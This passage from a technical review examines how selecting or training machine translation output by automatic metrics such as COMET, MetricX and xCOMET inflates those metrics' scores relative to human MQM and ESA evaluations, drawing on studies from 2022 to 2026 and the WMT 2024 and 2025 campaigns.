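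The English–German results were less favourable to the metrics. MBR decoding with COMET achieved a higher COMET score than beam search but produced more major errors (161 compared with 139). Tuned reranking reduced the total to 109, with fewer formality errors but more word-choice errors.

### Using MBR decoding to find a blind spot

Selecting translations by a metric favours those the metric scores too highly, so the selected translations can reveal the metric's mistakes. Amrhein and Sennrich (2022) used this idea to examine COMET in *Identifying Weaknesses in Machine Translation Metrics Through Minimum Bayes Risk Decoding*. They trained models to translate between German and English, and sampled 100 translations for each of about 1,000 sentences in each direction. They then selected translations from the same samples separately with COMET, BLEU and chrF++, a version of chrF that also matches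 words.

Reading the results showed that translations selected using COMET contained wrong numbers and names even when most of the candidates had them right. One gave 1980 as the year a musician left his band, when he had left in 1970.

To measure the problem, they wrote a script that compared the numbers in each source and translation, and then checked the mismatches by hand. About 3% of the numbers were false alarms, such as "3 pm" translated as "15:00". The real errors, as a share of all numbers, were as follows:

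| Metric used for selection | Wrong numbers |
|---|---|
| BLEU | 4.4% |
| chrF++ | 4.6% |
| COMET trained on overall scores | 7.2% |
| COMET trained on MQM | 16.6% |

Surprisingly, the version of COMET trained on expert error marks did worst. Most of the gap between it and the other version disappeared when the researchers compared candidates with human references instead of with each other. It seems to have worked poorly with flawed references, which are unavoidable in MBR decoding.

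The evidence on names is weaker. In English–German, COMET's selections matched the names in the reference less often than BLEU's or chrF++'s did. But in German–English, the COMET version trained on overall scores did about as well as BLEU.

In a second experiment, Amrhein and Sennrich measured COMET's sensitivity directly by changing one detail in a human translation and recording how far its average score against the 100 samples fell. Changing a number lowered the score by 0.04 on average, a name by 0.07 and an ordinary noun by 0.23. Switching to a second valid human translation moved the score up or down by 0.11 on average. A candidate with the wrong year can therefore be selected because its wording happens to score slightly better.

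COMET may have been trained on too few such errors. The researchers added about 61,000 examples with a damaged number or name to the original 640,000, and lowered the human scores of the added examples by a fixed amount. With the largest reduction, 0.8 standard deviations, COMET's average penalty for a changed number rose about tenfold, to 0.39, and exceeded its penalty for a changed noun. But it still penalised replacing a single digit less than replacing a letter in a noun. MBR decoding with the retrained COMET selected fewer wrong numbers and names, but for each error type in each translation direction, at least one of the two older metrics still did better. Adding more synthetic examples didn't help.

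Retraining hardly changed the correlation between COMET's scores for whole systems and human scores from WMT 2020. This suggests that retraining had few side effects, but also that the standard test of a metric barely detects this blind spot.

### Why an overall score can miss a wrong digit

Amrhein and Sennrich did not have annotators rate the translations, so they didn't test whether human evaluation would have caught the errors. A single overall score might well not reflect them. The sentence about the band is fluent and has only one wrong digit, so an annotator who doesn't check the year against the source has no reason to mark it down. Some of the human scores used to train COMET may reflect the same oversight, a possibility the researchers left for future work.

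Averaging can hide a rise in errors even if annotators notice every one. Suppose that one segment in four contains a number, and that a wrong number lowers the segment's score by 30 points out of 100. Selecting translations with the better COMET version instead of chrF++ raised the error rate for numbers by 2.6 percentage points, which would lower the average score by only 0.2 points. Under MQM, with each wrong number marked as a major error, the average penalty would rise by about 0.03, less than a tenth of the English–German improvement that Freitag's team measured with the newer BLEURT. A metric could thus improve translations overall while adding wrong numbers, and neither average would reveal it. Researchers can search the passages marked in MQM annotations for numbers, and a simple script can find most mismatches without annotators.

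Annotators also find such errors much more easily when they can compare two versions. In *REBEAL*, Kim, Park and Kim (2026) showed native speakers a source text, a clean translation and a copy damaged in one of seven ways, including swapped names and reversed negations. The annotators chose the clean version 99.8% of the time and called the rest ties. Conditions were ideal because the two versions differed only in the planted damage. Real candidates often differ in many places, which gives annotators other reasons to prefer one.

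### Newer metrics and stronger translation models

Developers have since improved how metrics handle these errors. *xCOMET* (2023) describes a successor to COMET trained on more examples of bad translations. When its developers planted errors in English translations, the metric missed at most about 3% of swapped numbers and 4% to 10% of swapped names. They concluded that the earlier weakness seemed to be fixed.

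Kim and colleagues found that part of the problem remains. They swapped names in the reference and left the translation unchanged. When they swapped only a few names, the largest version of xCOMET scored the translation higher with the altered reference than with the original in 38% of segments, and MetricX-24 did so in 30%. This could affect MBR decoding, which uses other candidates as references, because those candidates may contain wrong names.

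Translation models have improved too, so the early studies are less informative about current systems. In the English–German test by Freitag's team, beam search had five times the MQM penalty of the human translation, which left many errors that selecting outputs by metric could remove. By 2024, the best machine system outscored the human reference in all three language pairs that WMT evaluated with MQM. When the ordinary output is that good, selection can improve it less, and any errors it introduces matter more.

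A 2024 study by Kovacs and colleagues generally found no such gain from a single metric. They suggest that the earlier gains came from fluency and style, which newer models already handle well. The error counts from the BLEURT experiment only partly support this, because major omissions and mistranslations also fell.

The error rates for numbers also reflect the models of the time, and Amrhein and Sennrich's models were not state of the art even then. *Investigating Numerical Translation with Large Language Models* (Tang, Yu and colleagues, 2025) still found error rates of up to 20% for large units such as "million" and "billion" when Llama 3.1 8B, a small open model, translated between Chinese and English. The strongest systems may make far fewer such errors, but none of these studies measured how many more those systems would make if a metric chose their output.

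## Google's 2024 study of decoding by a single metric

The early experiments did not show whether selecting translations by metric still helps when a model's ordinary output is already good. Kovacs and colleagues at Google tested this with a large language model whose greedy translations had fewer errors than the human references. MBR decoding with MetricX more than halved the average error score that MetricX assigned. Human raters, however, gave the selected translations a slightly higher penalty than the greedy ones, and more of that penalty came from errors of meaning.

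### Design of the experiment

The researchers gave Gemini 1.0 Pro five example translations in its prompt and sampled 128 translations of each source segment. They tried MBR decoding with twelve metrics and QE decoding with five, and computed automatic scores for 14 language pairs.

Human evaluation covered six of these pairs: Chinese to English, and English to German, Hindi, Malayalam, Swahili and Hausa. The researchers sampled 400 source segments for each pair. The texts for German and Chinese came from WMT 2023, and raters saw each segment within its document. The texts for the other pairs came from FLORES-200, a multilingual test set, and raters saw each segment alone.

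Raters marked errors under MQM with the usual weights. The results table lists nine to twelve versions per language pair, including the greedy translation, the human reference and the versions selected by metrics. One rater marked all versions of a segment, so differences in strictness between raters hardly affect the comparison. But no second rater checked the marks, and the study has no agreement figures.

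### Automatic gains and human results

Lower scores are better in both MetricX and MQM. In the table below, the MetricX column averages all 14 language pairs, while the human columns cover the six that people rated. "Other" includes errors of style, terminology and local conventions.

| Method | MetricX score | Human total | Accuracy | Fluency | Other |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Greedy decoding | 1.58 | 1.52 | 0.80 | 0.29 | 0.43 |
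| MBR decoding with MetricX | 0.656 | 1.59 | 0.98 | 0.30 | 0.30 |
| QE decoding with MetricX-QE | 0.899 | 1.77 | 1.06 | 0.33 | 0.38 |
| MetricX-QE shortlist, then MBR with MetricX | 0.662 | 1.53 | 0.95 | 0.26 | 0.32 |
| Many metrics, average rank | 1.09 | 1.27 | 0.70 | 0.30 | 0.28 |

MBR decoding with MetricX improved the MetricX score by 58%, while the penalty from human raters rose by 5%, which was not a statistically significant increase. The penalty rose more with MetricX-QE, and that increase was statistically significant.

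The lack of a gain in the human ratings is informative because the same ratings showed one for another method. Selecting by the average rank across many metrics reduced the penalty by 0.25 points (p < 0.001). Translations selected with MetricX improved by about 0.9 points according to that metric, and the human evaluation would very probably have shown a real improvement close to that size.

Several other learned metrics also overrated the selections made with MetricX. The average score from XCOMET-XXL, the largest version of xCOMET, rose from 82.3 to 85.5, and that from CometKiwi23-XXL, a QE metric from the COMET family, rose from 76.8 to 79.0. But the average COMET22 score fell slightly, from 85.2 to 84.9, and the average BLEURT score fell from 77.3 to 76.6, so a developer who checked either metric would have had a warning.

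Such warnings were not reliable, however. For Chinese–English, COMET22 fell by 0.6 points and the human penalty rose from 2.56 to 3.15. For English–Hindi, COMET22 fell by 0.4 points, but the human penalty also fell, from 0.95 to 0.70, a non-significant improvement.

For English–Malayalam, whether scores on other learned metrics reflected the drop in quality depended on the metric used for selection. QE decoding with MetricX-QE raised the human penalty from 1.74 to 2.60, and scores on six other learned metrics fell significantly. MBR decoding with IndicCOMET, a version of COMET for Indian languages, raised the penalty to 2.29, also a significant loss, but scores fell significantly on none of the nine other learned metrics and improved significantly on five. The only scores that got worse were from metrics that compare words or characters with a reference, and these often fall for good translations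 too.

### What the accuracy subscore adds

The next table splits the human penalties by language pair. Each cell shows the penalty for greedy decoding before the arrow and for MBR decoding with MetricX after it.

| Language pair | Total | Accuracy | Fluency | Other |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chinese–English | 2.56 → 3.15 | 1.72 → 2.57 | 0.42 → 0.28 | 0.42 → 0.30 |
| English–German | 2.22 → 2.38 | 1.06 → 1.24 | 0.46 → 0.50 | 0.69 → 0.64 |
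| English–Malayalam | 1.74 → 1.70 | 0.94 → 1.11 | 0.24 → 0.26 | 0.56 → 0.33 |
| English–Swahili | 1.03 → 1.08 | 0.58 → 0.59 | 0.14 → 0.17 | 0.31 → 0.32 |
| English–Hausa | 1.02 → 1.07 | 0.50 → 0.59 | 0.37 → 0.38 | 0.15 → 0.10 |
| English–Hindi | 0.95 → 0.70 | 0.32 → 0.32 | 0.17 → 0.24 | 0.46 → 0.14 |

The Chinese–English translations became smoother and less faithful. The accuracy penalty rose by 0.85 points, equivalent to one extra major error in every six segments. Even the total was significantly worse here, because fluency and style improved much less than accuracy declined.

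In English–Malayalam, the total penalty improved slightly, from 1.74 to 1.70, even though the accuracy penalty rose by 0.17 points. In English–Hindi, the total fell by a quarter, but accuracy didn't change. A reader who saw only these totals would conclude that selection had done no harm in Malayalam and had made the Hindi translations better in general. A protocol that collects a single score, such as direct assessment, would not show accuracy separately.

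Across the six pairs, the accuracy penalty rose by 0.18 points and the penalty for "other" errors fell by 0.13. Fluency in the narrow sense barely changed, and with MetricX it improved only in Chinese–English. Better style and terminology therefore masked more of the accuracy loss than better grammar did. Wrong terms can mislead readers, so some of the terminology corrections may also have restored meaning. The accuracy subscore is therefore an imperfect measure of lost meaning.

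The pattern also appears with metrics other than MetricX. The study contains 24 comparisons, each between greedy decoding and selection by a single metric in one language pair. By a count from the results table, the accuracy penalty was higher with metric selection in 20 of them, the same in one and lower in three. In Chinese–English, all ten selection methods, including the combinations of metrics, had a higher accuracy penalty and a lower fluency penalty than greedy decoding.

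The evidence for the subscores is weaker than the results table suggests. The significance marks for accuracy, fluency and other errors always match those for the total, and one appears beside a difference of only 0.01, so the marks probably come from tests of the total alone. The rise in accuracy errors is consistent across metrics and language pairs, but the researchers do not seem to have tested it separately.

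### How often accuracy and fluency disagree

*Feeding Two Birds or Favoring One?* (Shayegh, Peter and colleagues, 2025) examined how often a total can mislead in this way. The study used MQM data from WMT 2023 and 2024, split each penalty into adequacy and fluency, and compared every pair of systems. In 26% to 33% of pairs, depending on the dataset, one system was better on adequacy and the other on fluency.

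In those cases, the MQM total ranked the two systems in the same order as adequacy 86% of the time, so it is usually a good guide to adequacy when researchers compare different systems. This is mainly because the variance between systems was three times as large for adequacy as for fluency.

That reason may not hold for other comparisons. Shayegh and colleagues also built artificial systems from the same translations, some differing as much as possible in adequacy and others in fluency. On this balanced set, the total followed adequacy in only 74% of the disagreements. The total is weak evidence about meaning when two outputs differ mainly in style, as outputs from one translation model may, and as the greedy and selected Hindi translations did.

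The learned metrics also matched adequacy rankings more often than fluency rankings. When adequacy and fluency ranked the systems differently in the original data, COMET22 matched the adequacy ranking 67% of the time, and MetricX-24, a later version of MetricX, 64%. These results seem to conflict with Kovacs and colleagues' suggestion that decoding with one metric favours fluent but inaccurate translations.

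The two findings can both be true because they concern different tasks. Researchers rank systems by averaging a metric's scores over many segments, so the metric's isolated mistakes have little influence. When a system selects a translation, it takes the best-scoring of 128 samples, which may have scored best because the metric overlooked an error. A metric can therefore give adequacy more weight on average and still miss errors in the selected translations.

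### A delivery that was not out of stock

In one Chinese–English example, a customer has called a shop to ask whether an order has shipped. The next sentence gives the seller's answer, literally "not yet, can ship in the afternoon". The greedy translation keeps the answer short: "The seller said not yet, and it will be shipped in the afternoon." The rater gave it one penalty point for fluency and none for accuracy.

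MBR decoding with MetricX selected a version in which the seller says that "they don't have it in stock yet". The sentence reads well, but the source contains nothing about stock. The rater gave it 10 penalty points for accuracy, equivalent to two major errors. Decoding with XCOMET-XXL selected the same version.

The table below compares three of the eight distinct versions the researchers list. The last column gives each version's average rank among the eight under the four metrics shown, calculated from the published scores.

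| Version of "not yet" | Accuracy penalty | MetricX (lower is better) | MetricX-QE (lower is better) | CometKiwi23-XXL | COMET22 | Average rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| "not yet" (greedy) | 0 | 0.659 | 0.88 | 0.83 | 0.74 | 5.0 |
| Not in stock (selected with MetricX) | 10 | 0.259 | 0.94 | 0.70 | 0.68 | 5.9 |
| Not ready (selected with CometKiwi23-XXL) | 0 | 0.264 | 0.67 | 0.87 | 0.73 | 2.6 |

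MetricX gave the "not in stock" version the best score of the eight, only 0.005 better than a version with no marked errors. The other three metrics scored the "not in stock" version at or near the bottom. By average rank, it comes last and the "not ready" version comes first.

The human protocol also mattered, because raters worked on whole documents and so saw the customer's question. "Not yet" could mean several things, and only that question makes clear that the order has not shipped. If raters had seen only the isolated sentence, as they did for the FLORES-200 texts, they might have accepted the mention of stock as a reasonable guess.

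The example also shows the weakness of relying on one rater. The same person gave the "not ready" version no accuracy penalty but gave a 5-point penalty to another version with almost the same wording, "it is not yet ready". Using one rater for all versions removes differences in strictness between people, but not a rater's own inconsistency.

### Why combining metrics worked better

The most successful methods in the study selected translations with several metrics at once. In the simplest, each metric ranks the 128 samples from 0 (best) to 127 (worst), and the system keeps the sample with the lowest average rank. Using ranks allows metrics with different scales to be combined. A translation that only one metric overrates will usually lose, as the "not in stock" version does in the table.

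Kovacs and colleagues suggest that combining metrics works because different metrics make different mistakes, and their results support this. Combining the closely related MetricX-QE and MetricX gave a human penalty of 1.53, no better than greedy decoding, and accuracy was still worse. The ensemble in the first table, which added COMET22, BLEURT and several others to these two, reduced the penalty to 1.27. Variety seems to matter more than the number of metrics, since an ensemble about half the size, without the metrics that match words or characters, did almost as well (1.28).

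The ensemble scored 1.09 on MetricX, where lower is better, while selecting with MetricX alone scored 0.656, so anyone comparing the two methods by MetricX would have chosen the worse one.

Combining metrics did not solve the problem for every language pair. In Chinese–English, the ensemble had a total penalty of 2.49, close to the 2.56 for greedy decoding, and its accuracy penalty was slightly higher (1.80 against 1.72). It avoided most of the damage that MetricX caused but did not make the translations more faithful. Averaging the metrics' ranks doesn't help if all the metrics in an ensemble overlook the same kind of error.

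Using many metrics also requires more computing. To reduce this, the researchers tested a two-step method that uses QE metrics to shortlist 32 samples and then applies MBR decoding only to those, which cuts the number of pairwise comparisons to a sixteenth. With a varied set of metrics, the two-step method had a human penalty of 1.27, the same as the full ensemble.

### Why the earlier studies found gains

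Several earlier studies, including the BLEURT experiment, had found that people preferred translations selected by a single metric. Kovacs and colleagues suggest possible reasons why their results differed, and their own data can be used to test these reasons in part.

Their main explanation is that translation models have improved, leaving fewer errors for selection to remove. Greedy output had a lower penalty than the human reference in five of the six language pairs. (The researchers write that it did so in all six, but in their table the Chinese–English reference has 2.42 points and greedy decoding 2.56.) But the ensembles selected better translations from the same 128 samples, so the single metrics missed improvements that were available.

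Their suggestion that the earlier gains came from fluency and style fits the low fluency penalty for greedy decoding, 0.29 points. But the penalty for style, terminology and similar errors still fell when MetricX selected the translations, so some benefit remained. The bigger contrast with the BLEURT experiment is in accuracy, which improved in that experiment but got worse in 2024, and a smaller gain in fluency cannot explain that loss.

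MetricX compares a candidate only with other translations, not with the source, so fluent but invented content can score well if it occurs in many of the samples. This may also contribute to the accuracy penalty, but MetricX-QE does use the source, and its selections had an even higher penalty.

The researchers also considered whether unfamiliar text was the cause. The WMT 2023 data include speech transcripts and social media posts, which are scarce in the metrics' training data. If unfamiliarity were the cause, news should have been affected least. In English–German, however, selecting with MetricX raised the penalty for news from 1.95 to 3.47 and slightly lowered it for speech, social media posts and user reviews. These subsets are small, and the researchers found no clear effect of text type.

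The choice of metric is harder to rule out. Raters did not evaluate any translations selected with BLEURT alone in 2024. Instead, the researchers checked how well each metric's scores matched the human penalties for translations that raters had already marked, and concluded that a different metric would probably not have done much better. For English–German, however, BLEURT's scores had a Kendall correlation of 0.134 with the human penalties when other samples served as references. This tied with the best single metric, while MetricX had a correlation of 0.089. BLEURT might therefore have beaten MetricX in the language pair where it had succeeded before.

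The study also tested only one translation model with one sampling method, and mostly short segments. For MetricX, the human penalty rose significantly only in Chinese–English. Still, across the 24 comparisons with single metrics, six showed a significantly higher penalty than greedy decoding and none a significantly lower one. If selection made no difference, one or two significant results would be expected by chance, in either direction. This is good evidence that selecting by a single metric did not improve on greedy decoding for this model, but the size of the loss in any one language pair is uncertain.

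### Why a related metric does not restore trust

Developers often use one metric to select translations and another to evaluate them. *Adding Chocolate to MINT* (Pombal, Guerreiro and colleagues, 2025) examines what can go wrong. It uses the term "metric interference" for cases where the metric used to evaluate a system, or a related metric, has already influenced the system's output. Interference can be direct, as in MBR decoding, or indirect, as when developers use a metric to choose the training data.

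Indirect interference did less damage in their experiments. They trained a small model on 80,000 translation examples, selected either at random or using one of three QE metrics. For English–Chinese, the model trained on each metric's selection scored highest on that metric, and sometimes on closely related metrics too. But models trained on filtered data also scored better than the one trained on random data on most metrics, including those based on word matching.

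To study direct interference, the researchers compared two ways of improving a translation model called Tower-v2. The first was to switch from the 7-billion-parameter version to the 70-billion-parameter version, using greedy decoding for both. The second was to keep the smaller model and choose among 20 candidate translations using MBR decoding with COMET. For each English–Chinese segment, they recorded how much the COMET and chrF scores changed.

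With the larger model, COMET and chrF moved in the same direction for more than 70% of segments. With MBR decoding, this fell to around 63%, and in about a third of segments COMET rose while chrF fell. Where chrF stayed the same, COMET rose by almost 2 points on average. Normally, a gain of that size would mean people prefer the new system about 95% of the time.

chrF is a poor judge of correct rewordings, so its disagreement with COMET doesn't prove that COMET was wrong. The comparison with BLEURT is more revealing. When the researchers selected translations with BLEURT instead, COMET scores shifted in the same way, though less strongly. COMET had played no part in the selection.

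The likely reason is that learned metrics are similar. COMET and BLEURT scores for translations of the same source had a correlation of 0.75. Part of that correlation reflects real differences in quality, which both metrics can detect, but the rest can come from shared mistakes. For example, if both metrics overrate translations that omit "almost", selecting with BLEURT will produce more such translations, and COMET will also score them highly.

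Using general-purpose language models as judges does not avoid the problem. The researchers ran MBR decoding with Prometheus 2, a language model trained to evaluate text. The average Prometheus 2 score rose from 3.54 to 4.06, while the COMET and chrF scores both fell.

Pombal and colleagues then compared COMET with human scores from WMT 2024. Tower-v2 with COMET-based MBR decoding had ranked first by automatic metrics in all 11 language pairs, but not in the human evaluation. For English–Chinese, they compared it with GPT-4, the system that people rated highest. COMET's scores for Tower-v2 were distorted relative to human scores in a similar way to how they were distorted relative to chrF. They plot this distortion but do not calculate how much correlation was lost.

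They do report how often COMET and human judges agreed on which of two translations was better. The two agreed in 50% of all comparisons involving Tower-v2, and in 45% when the other translation came from one of the strongest systems. This measure is strict, because when people gave two translations the same score, COMET had to give them exactly the same score to count as agreeing. There is no matching figure for Tower-v2 without MBR decoding, so interference may explain only part of the disagreement.

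Switching to another learned metric didn't help. To compare whole systems, the researchers used soft pairwise accuracy, which measures how closely a metric matches human judges in both its ranking and its statistical confidence, with 1 being a perfect match. In this table, the "all competitors" column averages the results for all pairs of systems that include Tower-v2, and the last column averages only the pairs that match Tower-v2 with the strongest competitors.

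| Evaluation metric | Role in Tower-v2's output | All competitors | Strongest competitors |
|---|---|---|---|
| COMET | Selected the translations | 0.828 | 0.678 |
| MetricX | None known | 0.822 | 0.652 |
| xCOMET | None known | 0.820 | 0.648 |
| chrF | None known | 0.596 | 0.456 |
| Corrected COMET | Selected the translations | 0.828 | 0.685 |

MetricX and xCOMET did slightly worse than COMET, even though COMET had selected the output. chrF is less closely related to COMET but is also much less accurate. A metric independent of the one used for selection helps only if it is accurate.

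The last row shows the researchers' solution, MintAdjust, which estimates what COMET's score would have been if COMET had not selected the translation, without using human ratings. For each language pair, they took Tower-v2's greedy translations and trained a statistical model to predict their COMET scores from their scores on four other metrics. They then gave the model the four metrics' scores for the selected translations and used its prediction in place of the inflated COMET score.

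The correction did not improve the score averaged over all competitors, and with the strongest competitors it raised the score only from 0.678 to 0.685. Other choices of metrics and training systems raised the overall score to as much as 0.866, but the researchers compared these versions on the same test data, so the best result may partly reflect luck.

The correction also relies on metrics that may overrate the selected translations. Pombal and colleagues acknowledge this and hope that combining several metrics dilutes their biases. If none of the four penalizes a missing "almost", the statistical model has no information it could use to lower the score.

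## The top automatic scorer at WMT 2025 under human evaluation

Tower-v2 led the automatic scores in all its language pairs at WMT 2024 but lost that lead when people judged the output. At WMT 2025, Shy-hunyuan-MT, a 7-billion-parameter translation model based on Tencent's Hunyuan, similarly came first in the automatic ranking for every language pair except one. Human evaluators favoured Gemini 2.5 Pro, a general-purpose model from Google, which reached the top group in 14 of 16 pairs.

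Shy-hunyuan-MT was trained with GRPO, a reinforcement learning method. The model translates each source several times, and training then makes the translations with above-average rewards more probable. The reward combined scores from XCOMET-XXL and from the language model DeepSeek V3, which was given GEMBA's judging instructions. Kocmi and colleagues, who organised the campaign, suggest that this reward may explain the system's drop under human evaluation, but the campaign did not include a version trained without it.

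### How AutoRank combined five metrics

WMT25 had too many entries for people to judge them all, so the organisers used a combined automatic score, AutoRank, to choose about 18 systems per language pair. They took the eight best "constrained" systems, which have open weights and at most 20 billion parameters, and then the highest-ranked of the remaining systems. AutoRank was the official result for the systems left out and for 15 further language pairs that had no human evaluation.

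For most language pairs, AutoRank used three learned metrics (MetricX-24-Hybrid-XL, XCOMET-XL and CometKiwi-XL) and two language models, GPT-4.1 and Command A, that judged translations using GEMBA-ESA. The organisers hoped that the different types would offset each other's weaknesses. For example, metrics that use a reference are less reliable when the reference is poor, while QE metrics can overrate fluent text in the wrong language. The GEMBA-ESA instructions name the target language to prevent this.

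Because the metrics have different scales, the organisers rescaled each one:

rescaled score = (system's score − median score) ÷ (best score − 25th percentile)

The divisor ignores the lowest quarter of systems, so a few terrible translations cannot shrink the score differences between the good systems. The organisers averaged the five rescaled scores and stretched the averages onto a scale from 1 for the best system to the number of systems for the worst, so AutoRank shows how far apart the systems are as well as their order.

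*Preliminary Ranking of WMT25 General Machine Translation Systems* (Kocmi, Avramidis and colleagues, 2025) lists the scores of 37 systems for English to Egyptian Arabic. The table below applies the formula to two of them. Higher is better in every row.

| Metric | Shy-hunyuan-MT | GPT-4.1 | Shy-hunyuan-MT, rescaled | GPT-4.1, rescaled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CometKiwi-XL | 0.658 | 0.534 | 0.80 | −0.14 |
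| MetricX-24-Hybrid-XL | −5.7 | −7.8 | 0.67 | 0.17 |
| XCOMET-XL | 0.388 | 0.265 | 0.84 | 0.11 |
| GEMBA-ESA with Command A | 76.3 | 78.4 | 0.40 | 0.50 |
| GEMBA-ESA with GPT-4.1 | 75.0 | 84.1 | 0.38 | 0.70 |
| Average | | | 0.62 | 0.27 |

These averages give Shy-hunyuan-MT an AutoRank of 1.0 and GPT-4.1 an AutoRank of 6.5. Both language-model judges scored GPT-4.1 higher, but the three learned metrics scored Shy-hunyuan-MT higher by wider margins and accounted for three of the five scores.

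Three of the five components closely resembled the reward. XCOMET-XL is a smaller version of XCOMET-XXL, and both GEMBA-ESA judges used the same approach as the GEMBA reward with a different model. CometKiwi and MetricX were not in the reward, but their scores tend to correlate with those of other learned metrics. Before any human results existed, the preliminary report warned that developers had optimised some systems for the metrics in AutoRank and might have used language-model judges in the same way.

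### Where people placed the system

The next table shows ten language pairs in which Shy-hunyuan-MT had an AutoRank of 1.0, with the runner-up's value in brackets. Annotators used ESA except where marked MQM. MQM scores are penalties, so lower is better.

| Language pair | AutoRank (runner-up) | Human rank | Human score | Best other machine system |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| English–Japanese | 1.0 (2.3) | 8–12 | 79.9 | 85.8 |
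| English–Estonian | 1.0 (2.5) | 5–6 | 70.3 | 78.8 |
| English–Icelandic | 1.0 (1.8) | 5 | 63.2 | 77.6 |
| Czech–German | 1.0 (2.1) | 4–7 | 87.2 | 90.7 |
| English–Ukrainian | 1.0 (3.3) | 4–5 | 88.4 | 90.3 |
| English–Chinese | 1.0 (4.0) | 2–4 | 88.2 | 88.4 |
| English–Russian | 1.0 (4.2) | 2 | 80.2 | 83.4 |
| English–Italian | 1.0 (2.6) | 1–4 | 78.7 | 79.4 |
| Japanese–Chinese (MQM) | 1.0 (3.0) | 3–7 | 6.1 | 4.4 |
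| English–Korean (MQM) | 1.0 (2.5) | 1–3 | 2.5 | 2.7 |

A range such as 8–12 means that a statistical test could not reliably separate the system from the others in those places. The ranking also includes the human reference, which came first in English–Japanese, so Shy-hunyuan-MT was seventh among the machine systems there by average score.

The drop in rank is a poor guide to the difference in quality. Shy-hunyuan-MT fell furthest in rank in English–Japanese, where it was 5.9 points behind the best machine system. In English–Icelandic it ranked higher but was 14.4 points behind the best.

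Results from the two language pairs evaluated with MQM do not show whether marking errors by category is better at exposing this kind of system. Shy-hunyuan-MT tied for first place in one pair and ranked lower in the other, and the official ranking uses only the total penalty, without a separate accuracy score.

Despite these drops, Shy-hunyuan-MT was the best constrained system overall, winning that category in ten language pairs. It also had a higher average score than the human reference in seven of the 15 pairs that had one. The human results show that AutoRank overrated the system relative to its competitors, but they do not show that training on the reward made it worse. The training may well have improved its translations while raising its automatic scores by much more than the improvement justified.

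### Whether the reward explains the drop

A system in first place can only stay there or fall, so some drop is likely in any comparison of two imperfect rankings. Other systems provide a better test, so the table below compares each system's AutoRank place with its place by human score, counting only machine systems that people evaluated. It leaves out Egyptian Arabic, for reasons given below, and Bhojpuri and Maasai, for which AutoRank used only chrF++. The organisers ran the three commercial models, GPT-4.1, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude 4, with a standard prompt.

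| System | Use of metrics listed by the organisers | Language pairs | Average change under human evaluation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yolu | MBR decoding | 10 | 3.7 places lower |
| Laniqo | MBR decoding and QE | 11 | 3.5 lower |
| Shy-hunyuan-MT | Reward in training | 13 | 2.5 lower |
| CommandA-WMT | MBR decoding | 13 | 2.4 lower |
| UvA-MT | None | 12 | 2.3 lower |
| GPT-4.1 | None | 13 | 0.3 higher |
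| Wenyiil | MBR decoding and QE | 10 | 0.8 higher |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | None | 13 | 0.8 higher |
| Algharb | MBR decoding and QE | 10 | 2.2 higher |
| Claude 4 | None | 13 | 4.1 higher |

Systems that used metrics often fell, but Algharb and Wenyiil rose despite using both MBR decoding and quality estimation, and Algharb came first in English–Chinese. UvA-MT, which has no listed use of metrics, fell almost as far as Shy-hunyuan-MT. Part of its fall came from writing Serbian in the wrong script, and without Serbian its average drop is 1.9 places.

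The list is also a rough guide to which teams used metrics. It does not record which metric a team used for MBR decoding, and a team could use metrics to filter its training data without appearing in that column. WMT supplied CometKiwi scores for the training data to make filtering easier.

Gemini 2.5 Pro was the sole runner-up in AutoRank in seven of the 13 language pairs. Human evaluators ranked it first among the machine systems in six of those pairs and second in the other. CommandA-WMT or In2x, which both used MBR decoding, was runner-up in five pairs, and human evaluators ranked the runner-up between fifth and twelfth in those pairs. Gemini may simply be the stronger model, but its results show that a system near the top of AutoRank could also rank near the top under human evaluation.

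Kaze-MT, a Japanese–Chinese entry, relied on metrics more directly. Tan and Monz (2025), in *Simple Test Time Scaling for Machine Translation*, sampled 512 translations of each paragraph from Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct, a general-purpose model, without training it further. The system ranked the samples with three QE metrics and kept the one with the best average rank. Kaze-MT placed fourth in AutoRank but 8th–13th in the human evaluation.

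Two of the metrics Kaze-MT used for selection, CometKiwi-22 and MetricX-24, were closely related to metrics in AutoRank. All three learned metrics in AutoRank rated Kaze-MT above Claude 4, but both language-model judges rated Claude 4 higher. Human annotators also preferred Claude 4, giving it 5.9 penalty points and Kaze-MT 8.6. Tan and Monz name the overlap between metrics and the general gap between metrics and human preferences as possible causes. People did not evaluate Kaze-MT's output without selection, so selection may still have improved its translations.

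Learned metrics agreed only weakly with human rankings of WMT25 translations. In *UvA-MT's Participation in the WMT26 General Translation Shared Task*, Wu, Troshin and colleagues (2026) took eight random translations of each paragraph from the WMT25 human evaluation and tested how well metrics reproduced the order of the human scores. The best learned metric had a Kendall correlation of 0.05 for English–Chinese and 0.09 for English–Russian. For English–Chinese, the translation it scored highest was also the one people had scored highest in 14% of cases, compared with 12.5% for guessing.

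Inconsistent human scores can't fully explain this. The best language-model judges, which compared two translations at a time, reached 0.23 and 0.31 on the same data, so the human scores contained information that the learned metrics missed. Averaging over many paragraphs helps a metric rank whole systems, but *In the Blind* found weak agreement at the system level too. Across seven WMT25 language pairs, the average Kendall correlation with the human ranking was 0.29 for MetricX, 0.17 for CometKiwi and 0.12 for xCOMET, the metric family used in the reward.

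However, random error in AutoRank would not put the same 7-billion-parameter model first in one language pair after another. Shy-hunyuan-MT must have consistently done something that raised its AutoRank score but that human evaluators valued less. The most plausible source is training on the reward, because the reward closely matched AutoRank, but the model's other training could also have produced a style that learned metrics score highly.

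### A score of 3.2 that need not mean lost meaning

The largest drop was in English to Egyptian Arabic, where Shy-hunyuan-MT had an AutoRank of 1.0 and a human score of 3.2 out of 100. Kocmi and colleagues observed that systems tended to write Modern Standard Arabic instead of Egyptian Arabic. Such a translation fails the task but may preserve all of the source's meaning, so this drop is not the clearest case of metric gaming.

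Algharb and Wenyiil did well in several other pairs but scored 3.2 and 1.4 here. A commercial translation service scored 1.7, so the problem was not specific to Shy-hunyuan-MT or its reward.

ESA has no category for the wrong language variety, so neither a score near zero nor the error marks show whether a translation lost the meaning or used the wrong variety of Arabic. Arabic annotators marked only 0.4 major errors per segment, yet the evaluated translations averaged about 30 points. English–Serbian translations averaged about 77 points, even though annotators marked 1.6 major errors per segment. Many Arabic scores must therefore reflect a judgement of the whole text that the number of marked errors does not explain.

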